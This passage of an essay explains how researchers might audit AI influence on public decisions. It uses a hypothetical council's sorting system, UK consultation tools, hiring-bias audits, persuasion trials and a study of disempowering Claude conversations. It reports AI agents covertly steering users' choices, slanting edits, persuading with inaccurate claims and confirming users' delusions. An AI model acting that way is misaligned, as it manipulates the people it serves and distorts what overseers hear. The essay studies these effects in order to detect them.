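This method suits the hypothetical sorting system much better than a coalition count. A researcher could run the system on one week's messages, then run it again without the night-bus district's messages. If the drafted options are the same both times, the district had no influence on the agenda that week. The test needs repeating because many AI systems give varying outputs for the same input. Over several years, the researcher could apply a proportionality rule that Bachmann and colleagues discuss, under which a group that makes up a given share of the people affected should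 be able to influence at least that share of decisions. If the district had 10% of the city's residents, its messages should affect at least 20 of 200 drafted options, so affecting only 2 would fall well short.

That shortfall would justify further investigation, but it would not prove unfairness. The district may have asked mostly for things that other districts also requested, in which case removing its messages would change little. Equal treatment is also a weak standard because, as Bachmann and colleagues note, a system that ignores everyone equally satisfies it. They also exclude the company that controls the system from the people whose preferences count, because it decides the rule. This makes sense mathematically, but a council could have a perfectly fair sorting system and still depend on a vendor that can replace it next month.

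### Who is really a member?

A formal measure needs a list of participants, and the official list may be misleading. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions and for the recommendation. Participants followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

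Because the agent's preference was random, this trial provides the comparison that Dahl's formula for power requires. The agent's support raised the probability that a participant would choose an option by 72 percentage points, so M is 0.72. Yet more than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. A coalition count would record one human decision-maker and no AI. Both options were defensible, so the participants had little reason to resist. They might have complied much less if the agent had favoured a bad option.

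The same influence could decide the vote of a whole committee. Suppose all five human members of the hypothetical committee consult the same AI system, which favours the same option for each of them, and each follows it 86% of the time independently of the others. The majority would then agree with the system about 98% of the time, yet all ten minimal coalitions would still be human. The 86% figure comes from a very different setting, and committee members who argue with each other are not independent, but the example shows that a correct count of votes can leave out much of the influence on a decision.

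Several AI systems can also amount to one participant. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that if a few companies and models dominate, a few decision-makers may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. The paper raises this as a concern and does not measure it, but voting theory shows why it would matter. In the committee of three people and two AI systems, each member has a 37.5% chance of changing the result if all five vote independently. If the two systems run on the same model and always vote together, their joint vote changes the result 75% of the time and each person's chance falls to 25%, even though people still hold three of the five seats. To detect this kind of bloc, a researcher would need to check whether the systems agree more often than their instructions and evidence would explain, since two good systems should both reject an unsafe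 bridge design.

Even among humans, decisive coalitions are difficult to observe. A committee's rules set how many votes a proposal needs, but the mayor's aide may be able to stop it with a telephone call. Voting records do not help much if most votes are unanimous, because a run of 5–0 results is equally consistent with majority rule, a private veto and a committee whose members agree. Close votes reveal more, as do interruptions. If the hypothetical AI system fails for two weeks and the committee cancels its meetings, the system was probably necessary in practice, even if the rules do not require it.

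Combining results from different parts of society is harder still. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency with a number between 0 and 1, but they describe it as conceptual shorthand, not a calibrated scale, and the number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. Moon and Boudreaux avoid a single total. They recommend that policymakers consider separate minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes domains such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want institutions to track the makeup of decisive coalitions over time and check whether human decision-making could be restored. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decisions, and Boudreaux would watch trends such as how often people override AI recommendations.

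A minimum level of human participation needs careful wording, because a committee can meet it even when its human members cannot pass anything on their own. Suppose the hypothetical city requires at least one person in every decisive coalition of its transport committee, which has three people and two AI systems. Under majority rule, the committee meets this requirement, and the three people can pass anything they agree on. If the city then raises the threshold to four votes out of five, every decisive coalition contains at least two people, which exceeds the requirement. But the people now need at least one AI system's vote to pass anything, even the addition of a night bus, although they can still block proposals such as a plan to abolish the buses.

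## How can one tell whether AI decides which options people see?

Coalition counts are a poor way to discover agenda control, so a researcher has to look for it directly, by comparing everything people submitted with what reached the decision-makers. This is easier with AI than it was with clerks, because a researcher can run the same letters through an AI system a hundred times, changing one word in each run. A clerk who sorted the same letters twice would remember the first time.

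### Where AI already filters

The best-documented cases are British government consultations, in which a ministry invites comments on a proposal. The government runs about 600 a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample of the responses, list the main themes, and then mark which themes each response mentions. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to do much of this work. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) describes its first live use, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult proposed a list of themes, officials edited and approved it, and Consult then assigned each response to themes from it. The list matters most, because nobody can count how many people made a point that isn't on it.

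The Scottish reviewers checked Consult's work on every response. According to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, an announcement by the UK's science and technology ministry, officials would soon stop doing this on major consultations, though they would still review the themes and could search the responses. The transport ministry's own tool had processed 200,000 responses by the time of the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Officials can use an ordinary chatbot for smaller exercises. In the Government Actuary's Department's *Half a million words analysed by AI*, staff describe using ChatGPT to summarise, in one or two paragraphs, the views in about 50 of the largest responses to a consultation.

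Employers use AI to filter job applicants. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Social media feeds filter posts, AI search answers filter web pages, and a policy draft with three alternatives leaves out all others.

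### What the consultation tools missed

In Scotland, both reviewers and Consult could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that no listed theme covered. Reviewers did so 793 times and Consult only 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently labelled some people who gave an unlisted reason as giving none, which is similar to what happened to the hypothetical night-bus requests. The figure of 793 is somewhat too high as a count of missed points, because reviewers admitted that they sometimes used "Other" for general negativity or because they had overlooked a listed theme.

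The reviewers later realised that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list, which Consult produced and then condensed. They had seen that list, and afterwards thought they should have trusted it more and made fewer changes. These themes were therefore lost while the software and the officials were shortening the list. A researcher who compared the responses with only the final themes would have wrongly concluded that Consult had never identified them, so an audit needs a saved copy of the list from every stage.

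The Department for Transport tested what its tool misses when nobody corrects it. People who had not seen the tool's output drew up 165 themes from about 9,100 responses to 11 questions, and the tool then worked through the same responses. The department reports two measures:

recall = human themes that the tool also found ÷ all human themes

precision = tool themes that match a human theme ÷ all tool themes

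The tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had listed, a recall of 75%, which ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. Its precision was 50%, meaning that half of the themes it produced matched ones people had listed. The other half may have been points that people had missed, points they thought too minor to list, or inventions, and the department did not find out which. Another AI system judged whether themes matched and made some mistakes, so both percentages are approximate.

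On live consultations, officials started from the tool's themes and edited them after reading a sample of responses. The tool's original list contained 90% of the themes they ended up with. This figure is hard to compare with the 75%, because the live consultations covered different questions and some used a later version of the tool. The department also acknowledges that people who start from a list tend to stay close to it. A theme missing from both the tool's list and the officials' final list doesn't count as a miss. Boudreaux told RAND that he lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Officials on a railway consultation did much the same, drawing up a list by hand and then using the tool's themes only to check it.

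The number of responses officials read also limits what they can catch. In one example, the department's calculator recommends a random sample of 120 out of 5,000 responses, assuming that every theme appears in at least 5% of them. A theme that common is almost certain to turn up in the sample, but one that 50 people mention has about a 70% chance, and one that 25 people mention has about a 45% chance. The tool also searches separately for rare but important points, which the department calls "golden insights", and officials review those too. But the department tested this feature only on live consultations, where officials had already seen the tool's suggestions.

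The largest of these evaluations, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of a consultation on disability benefits, involved 125 reviewers. In its main phase, they checked 70,738 responses and marked 4.5% as making a point that no listed theme covered. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41%) and people who did not (4.39%). This is good evidence that the list did not miss a very common theme or neglect disabled people in particular. Still, 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and the percentage does not show whether they made thousands of different points or a few shared ones. When the evaluation checked whether Consult had changed the ranking of themes, it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. This was reasonable, because small changes in frequency can move a rare theme up or down several places, but it meant that the check could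 not have detected the loss of a small group's main concern.

### Do minority views survive a summary?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this with two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote their opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Eighteen AI models summarised all 1,000 opinions. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

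Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size does not explain the result.

These gaps are small, but in a wider comparison in the same paper, the best and worst of the 18 models were also less than 0.1 apart in overall quality. The scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48), so individual scores are unreliable, though averages over hundreds of opinions are less affected. A bigger difficulty is deciding who counts as a minority, since the two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Some respondents who were unsure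 about tariffs felt that they were alone, although many others had written much the same. Another respondent thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and did not realize how unusual this view was. Some omissions are also reasonable. For example, a minister probably does not need to hear that one respondent uses AI to help ferment kombucha.

The people who want a night bus in the hypothetical city may not fit either definition. They agree with one another, state their request plainly, and are few only because their district is small. To protect them, an auditor would have to check whether each district's requests survive, which a general test of minority views might not do.

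### Changing one detail at a time

Economists developed another kind of audit to study discrimination in hiring. They sent employers pairs of fictitious applications that differed in only one respect, such as the applicant's name. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts a 2004 American experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names. Researchers can test AI the same way, much more cheaply.

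Gao and colleagues used paired résumés to audit 14 language models released over three years and found that the direction of the racial gap reversed between earlier and later releases. An audit can therefore become out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model. Similarly, small changes in the instructions for the Department for Transport's consultation tool affected its results, and staff had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever they changed models.

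Some effects are also too rare for a small audit to catch. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 1,073 résumés written for 232 job titles, varied the race and gender that the names suggested, and had AI models produce nearly a million summaries. It found rare but consequential differences, mainly in how the summaries evaluated the candidates. If changing a name spoiled one summary in a thousand, an audit of 300 pairs of résumés would miss the problem about 74% of the time. An applicant whose summary was spoiled might never reach an interview, and the employer would have no reason to suspect anything.

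Paired tests are very good at showing whether a particular detail matters, but someone has to think of the detail first. Race and gender are obvious candidates because the law forbids discrimination on those grounds, and New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Nobody would think to test the words "night bus" without already suspecting a problem, so paired tests work best after someone has compared the full input with the output.

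### Randomising who gets the filter

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to assign it to some people and not others at random. Twitter did this with its personalised feed in an experiment published in 2022. According to *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, the experiment showed that personalisation systematically amplified political content, but unevenly across the political spectrum. Without random assignment, the company could not have ruled out that users with the personalised feed were already more interested in politics.

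The experiment measured what the algorithm showed people, but it did not establish whether the extra posts changed anyone's mind. It also depended on the company's cooperation. Outside researchers could reorder a feed in volunteers' browsers without asking the company, but they could not restore posts that the platform had already filtered out.

### A hypothetical audit of the council

The hypothetical council's AI system turned 200 requests from residents into 20 options over seven meetings. To audit it, a researcher obtains all 200 requests in their original words, without the system's categories. Two people who know the city but have not seen the system's options read every request and agree on a set of themes. Each then draws up their own list of 20 options without using AI.

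Another person, who does not know who or what produced a given list, marks the requests that the council would satisfy if it passed everything on that list. A theme's survival rate is the share of its requests that this person marks.

| Theme of the hypothetical requests | Requests | Survive on the AI's list | Survive on the first human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 80 | 72 (90%) | 64 (80%) |
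| Street lighting | 40 | 30 (75%) | 28 (70%) |
| Parks | 30 | 18 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Existing bus routes | 30 | 15 (50%) | 15 (50%) |
| Night bus | 12 | 0 (0%) | 9 (75%) |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| All | 200 | 136 (68%) | 136 (68%) |

Both lists would satisfy 136 residents, so the overall survival rate does not distinguish them. The AI's list is better for people who want potholes fixed and worse for people who want a night bus, though three of the 12 wanted a route that the human list also left out. If the researcher had used the system's own categories, the night-bus requests would have counted as complaints about existing routes. The survival rate for that theme would have been 15 out of 42, or 36%, which is low, but nobody could have told from it that the night bus was missing.

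A single option, the night bus, accounts for all nine requests that survived, so the 12 requests are not 12 separate pieces of evidence. One person might have included it on a whim, which is why there is a second human list. If the second person, like the system, left it out, the system's choice would be within the normal range of human disagreement, which is wide. In the disability benefits consultation, two reviewers working from the same list assigned exactly the same themes to a response only 65% of the time. If both people include the night bus, and the same thing happens again over the next few months, chance is unlikely to be the explanation.

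The researcher can then look for the cause by resubmitting a night-bus request with one change. If the request gets through with an address from another district, the system is treating districts differently. If it gets through only when "night bus" is changed to "a new bus route", the fault is probably in how the system sorts messages. The researcher needs to run each version several times.

To measure the effect on the council itself, the city could randomly choose meetings at which councillors receive the original requests instead of the system's list. They would have about 29 requests to read per meeting, which is tolerable for a trial. But suppose that an issue from a small district comes to a vote at 10% of meetings with the system's list and 30% of meetings without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level, the city would need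 about 62 meetings of each kind, which would take more than two years if the council meets weekly. Councillors who had once read about the night bus would also remember it at later meetings, whichever list they received. A better trial would involve many cities, each using either the system's list or the original requests throughout.

### Why a difference is not yet a harm

The table shows that the hypothetical system selects against the night bus compared with one person's list, but not that this person's list is better. For a fairer comparison, the researcher could give the 200 requests to the clerk who did the job before, or check how often that district's requests reached the council in earlier years. If the clerk had also been ignoring requests for a night bus, the system would only be continuing an omission that existed before the city automated the job.

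AI can also filter less than people do. The Department for Transport says that officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation, whereas its tool processes all of them. Some of the Scottish reviewers thought that Consult reduced bias because it took its themes from the responses rather than from what officials expected to read. The reviewers split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they had information that Consult lacked about the decisions the government had to make. This was probably a good choice, but it also affected what ministers would see.

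To show harm, the researcher would still have to meet Lukes's two requirements by showing that the night bus would otherwise have had a real chance and explaining how the system removed that chance. A high survival rate does not rule out harm either. In the setter model, the road-repair budget reached a vote even though most of the committee would have preferred a different budget.

### What these audits cannot reach

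Outsiders often can't get the data they would need. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to a call for evidence in 2025 and used an AI tool, Consult, to help analyse them. In its *Interim summary of responses*, the commission reports that it compared the tool's output with human reviewers' work on a sample and found a high level of agreement. Anyone who wanted to repeat the comparison would need the responses. The environment minister Emma Hardy told parliament in *Independent Water Commission* (2025) that it was for the commission to decide whether to publish them. Consult's code is public, which helps researchers understand the method, but they can't tell from the code what happened to a particular person's response.

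Agencies could disclose more without publishing every comment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American agencies use AI to group public comments by the issues they raise, explain how they considered each group, and reveal how much weight they gave different kinds of comment. Form letters, for example, could count as evidence of how many people care about an issue but not as independent technical evidence. Disclosing the weights would let people object to them, but people would also need to be able to look up their own comments to find out whether the system had put them in the wrong group.

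Even with complete records, an auditor sees only what people submitted. The full set of options also includes ideas that no resident thought of and requests that people never sent. If the 12 hypothetical residents give up on the night bus and stop writing, the system will receive 188 requests and satisfy 136 of them. Its survival rate will rise from 68% to 72%, even though the system has not improved. The city should therefore track how many requests come from each district and ask people who have stopped writing why they stopped, since a fall in requests might also mean that the district's problems have been solved or that its residents have moved away.

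The hardest case is when every institution uses the same model or very similar ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that this could narrow the range of problems and arguments that reach public debate, without converting anyone to a single ideology. Using similar models would also weaken the audits. In the study of minority views, all 18 models represented the self-described minority less well, so a city that compared one model's summary with another's might have missed most of the problem. The researchers found it because they compared the summaries with the opinions themselves.

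When employers screen applicants with the same AI model, one person could be shut out of many jobs at once. Suppose ten employers each shortlist a quarter of their applicants. If they choose independently, an average applicant has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model with the same criteria, the chance is 75%. Real employers fall between these extremes because they partly agree about who is qualified. Each employer's audit of its own shortlist would find the same rejection rate in either case, so someone would have to compare shortlists across employers. Shortlists drawn up by people would remain a useful check, provided those people had not used the same model to help them.

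## How can one tell whether AI shapes what people want?

If the hypothetical city's chatbot talks residents out of wanting a night bus, an audit of their requests will find nothing missing. As with a filter, the most reliable way to measure the chatbot's effect is to randomly choose which residents talk to it.

### Chatbots that argue for a position

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran trials of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model told to argue for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told to stress facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while models simply told to be as persuasive as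 possible moved it by 8.3 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

People who never talk to a chatbot still hear from neighbours, newspapers and campaigners, so it also matters how persuasive AI is compared with a person trying just as hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had about eight hours of paid research time and could win a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. When AI's messages were made as short and slow as a debater's, it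 lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same political statements again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with a very persuasive AI can therefore have a small but measurable effect on political opinions months later. However, the participants were paid volunteers who discussed politics for about 14 minutes, and few people would talk that long to a chatbot that kept bringing up a political issue.

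Researchers also need to measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. The kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most, so an opinion survey in the hypothetical city could miss an effect on whether residents sign a petition for the night bus. Effects on behaviour can also fade. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI got people to donate more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

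There is less evidence about moral values, which presumably change more slowly than opinions on policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a trial in which about 50 people's moral judgments moved further in the chatbot's intended direction after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. The difference remained two weeks later, but was by then only just statistically significant. Because the trial was so small, it would be worth running a larger one.

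### Writing tools with a slant

People can usually tell when a chatbot is arguing about politics, but they may be less alert to a tool that helps them finish their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments from March 2026 with more than 2,500 participants, who wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had slanted towards one answer.

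People who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had not. About three-quarters of those who had AI help thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and a warning that AI can make mistakes did not protect them. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, presumably because they still read them. If the hypothetical city logged only which suggestions its staff accepted, it would miss this part of the effect. The participants gave their opinions after writing the essays, and the shift might fade, as the chatbots' effects did.

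The researchers had slanted this assistant on purpose, so the experiments do not show that ordinary writing tools have the same effect. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to offer some arguments and examples and leave out others. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for slants nobody had asked for. They told nine AI models to turn people's texts on contested topics into better posts while keeping the original meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

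The models' edits tended to push posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and away from atheism, and models from different companies mostly pushed the same way. When asked directly, the models expressed favourable views of atheism, yet they tended to edit posts against it, so asking for their opinions would not have been enough to show how they edit.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of the same essays, which people had written in 2021. The AI revisions moved the essays in a common direction, even when the AI was told to correct only the grammar. Human revisions also changed the essays' meaning, but less and in more varied ways. In a separate trial, extensive use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question.

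An essay can be neutral even if its writer is not, so researchers have to measure the text and the person separately. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested how AI help affected readers' impressions of writers' views, using paragraphs of political opinion that 2,939 writers composed with and without it. In the hypothetical city, a researcher could use a similar design, asking residents to state their opinion of the night bus privately and then asking other people to judge it from their letters. If the letters seem much less enthusiastic than the residents are, the writing tool has distorted what the council hears. If the residents have become less enthusiastic too, compared with others who wrote without the tool, it has also affected what they want.

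### The same shift for good and bad reasons

People may change their minds because they heard a good argument, so a shift in opinion alone does not show that anything went wrong. But the persuasion trials suggest that people often can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation and found that persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials, the training and prompting methods that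 made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Some models in the later experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a city could avoid part of the problem by choosing an accurate chatbot, though even an accurate one can mislead people by omission. A researcher could test for both problems by telling people what the chatbot got wrong or left out, then checking how much of the shift remains.

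| What each random group of hypothetical residents receives | Average support for the night bus (0–100) |
|---|---|
| A chat about a neutral topic | 50 |
| The chatbot's usual answers | 38 |
| The usual answers, then corrections and missing facts | 47 |
| Corrections and missing facts only | 51 |

The usual answers lower support by 12 points. The corrections and missing facts raise it by only one point among people who have not heard the chatbot's answers, but by nine among people who have. Most of the original shift therefore depended on residents not having this information. If support in the third group had stayed near 38, residents would probably have found the chatbot's case convincing even with fuller information, though people sometimes go on believing a false claim after hearing the correction.

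Someone also has to decide which missing facts to include. If the researcher alone chooses them, the test can become the kind of paternalism that Lukes's critics objected to. Supporters and opponents of the bus could instead each choose half of the facts.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Experiments can show how AI affects people who agree to take part, but not how often those effects occur in ordinary use. In a January 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use through about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not they did. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes the patient's understanding of the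 illness, but may or may not use that power in harmful ways.

AI models did most of the analysis. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one's potential for three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

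| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | About 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

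These are low rates, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. (A chart in Anthropic's own summary of the study shows about 9.5% for relationships.)

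Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it immediately. Anthropic stresses that users took an active part rather than being passively manipulated. They asked whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and usually accepted the answer. A researcher who looked only for signs of the AI pressing its views on people would therefore have missed much of what the study found.

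The ratings are fairly rough. The researchers compared 350 of them, covering 50 conversations, with one person's labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, so a rater who always answered "moderate" would be within one level of everything except "none".

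Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to small errors. If Claude had wrongly rated just 1 in 150 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, these mistakes would account for about 735 of the roughly 1,140 conversations behind the 0.076% figure. A random check of 50 screened conversations would have a 72% chance of containing no such mistake. Errors could also make the estimate too low. In a separate test, the screening step removed about 12% of the conversations that the full analysis rated as having moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues accept that their method gives a broad picture and not precise rates.

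### Why approval can mislead

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues rated the disempowerment potential of more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback. They found that, for all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Approval fell well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or made a judgment that wasn't really theirs, but stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This makes sense, because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while those who adopt a false belief think they have learned something. User ratings can therefore reveal harms that people have noticed, but people often don't notice harmful influence on their beliefs. The hypothetical city could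 easily get excellent ratings for a chatbot that has convinced residents, wrongly, that a night bus would double their taxes.

High approval might also mean that people were glad of the help. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. Someone who is frightened of her landlord may reasonably want a finished letter and no questions about her values. The feedback also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a direct verdict and others help in thinking the problem through, then asking both groups a month later whether they were happy with what they did.

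The question matters for training, because AI companies use people's preferences to decide which answers to encourage. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and selected the highest-scoring ones. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Selection did not strongly increase the rate, which the thumbs-up data might have led one to expect, but it didn't weed out such answers either.

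### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps conversations with feedback for longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues could also use them to look for changes over time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not identify the cause.

The timing of the increase roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a more sudden change. Conversations about risky subjects also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more comfortable talking to Claude about personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to give feedback.

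Better models could produce such a rise even if the number of conversations with disempowerment potential stayed the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one year, of which 400 contain basic mistakes and 20 others have disempowerment potential. The next year the model makes half as many basic mistakes, so users rate only 800 conversations, of which 20 again have disempowerment potential. The share has risen from 2% to 2.5%.

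A city tracking its own chatbot could avoid some of these problems by keeping a random sample of each year's conversations, with residents' consent. It could also put this year's questions to last year's version. If the old version gave much less slanted answers to the same questions, the change would be in the software rather than the residents. This works best for single questions, because in a long conversation a different answer would have changed what the resident said next.

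### What the transcripts leave out

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately. If a woman asks Claude every evening for a month whether her husband respects her, she may produce thirty conversations that are all rated mild. The researchers also cannot see what users do after they close the window. People who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so, which is why the researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

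The study also had to infer users' values from what they typed, so its finding of no actual distortion of value judgments is very weak evidence that there was none. The researchers relied on users to reveal the distortion in the same conversation, and they had not found any clear examples to test this part of the method on. Their rating scale also reflects a particular view of good advice. To get the best rating on value judgments, Claude has to offer several perspectives and avoid imposing a judgment, but many people would prefer a friend who told them plainly that their partner was treating them badly.

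Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models. If Claude models share a habit, such as calling people "toxic" after hearing only one side of a story, a Claude model may fail to recognise it as a problem. However, two of the four authors worked elsewhere, the team published its prompts so that others could repeat the analysis, and the results are not flattering to Claude.

Outside researchers have since had some access to the company's data. Anthropic (2026) describes a trial programme in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found, somewhat reassuringly, that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, but also that more than half involved handing over tasks with serious consequences. None of the groups tried to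 repeat the disempowerment study. They received only categories and percentages, which depended heavily on how they worded their questions, and Anthropic admits that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Volunteers who donated several months of conversations and agreed to interviews would provide much better evidence about their values, though such volunteers may be unusual.

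### Small pushes in the same direction

Better data on individuals would still leave out collective effects. Suppose that the hypothetical city's chatbot lowers every resident's support for the night bus by two points out of 100. A rater would probably find nothing worth flagging in any of the conversations. The city then holds a referendum in which every resident votes, choosing yes if their support is above 50 and no otherwise. If average support was 51 before the chatbot lowered it, and opinions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the two-point drop would cut the yes vote from 52% to 48%, and the bus would lose.

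This happens only because the chatbot pushes residents in the same direction. If it moved each of 100,000 residents two points up or down at random, the average would typically change by less than a hundredth of a point. Researchers therefore need to record the direction of an influence as well as its strength. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues used measure severity, so a chatbot with a slight but consistent slant could score better than one that sometimes gave terrible advice but had no consistent slant.

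Newspapers and election campaigns also push many people in the same direction, but they usually have rivals. If most people use the same few AI models, the models' influence may go unopposed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

A trial can detect a collective effect that is invisible in any single conversation. A researcher would need about 1,600 residents who use the chatbot and 1,600 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point shift at the usual 5% significance level. That is manageable for a city, and far fewer people than the political persuasion trials enrolled.

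People also influence one another, which can make the final shift larger than the initial one. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which an AI tool edits everybody's posts. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they read in other people's posts. Let *s* be the weight that people give to their original opinion, and *m* the weight that the tool gives to the writer's opinion when it edits a post. The rest of the edited post's opinion comes from the tool's own preferred position. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, then:

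long-run shift = initial shift × (1 − *s*) ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)]

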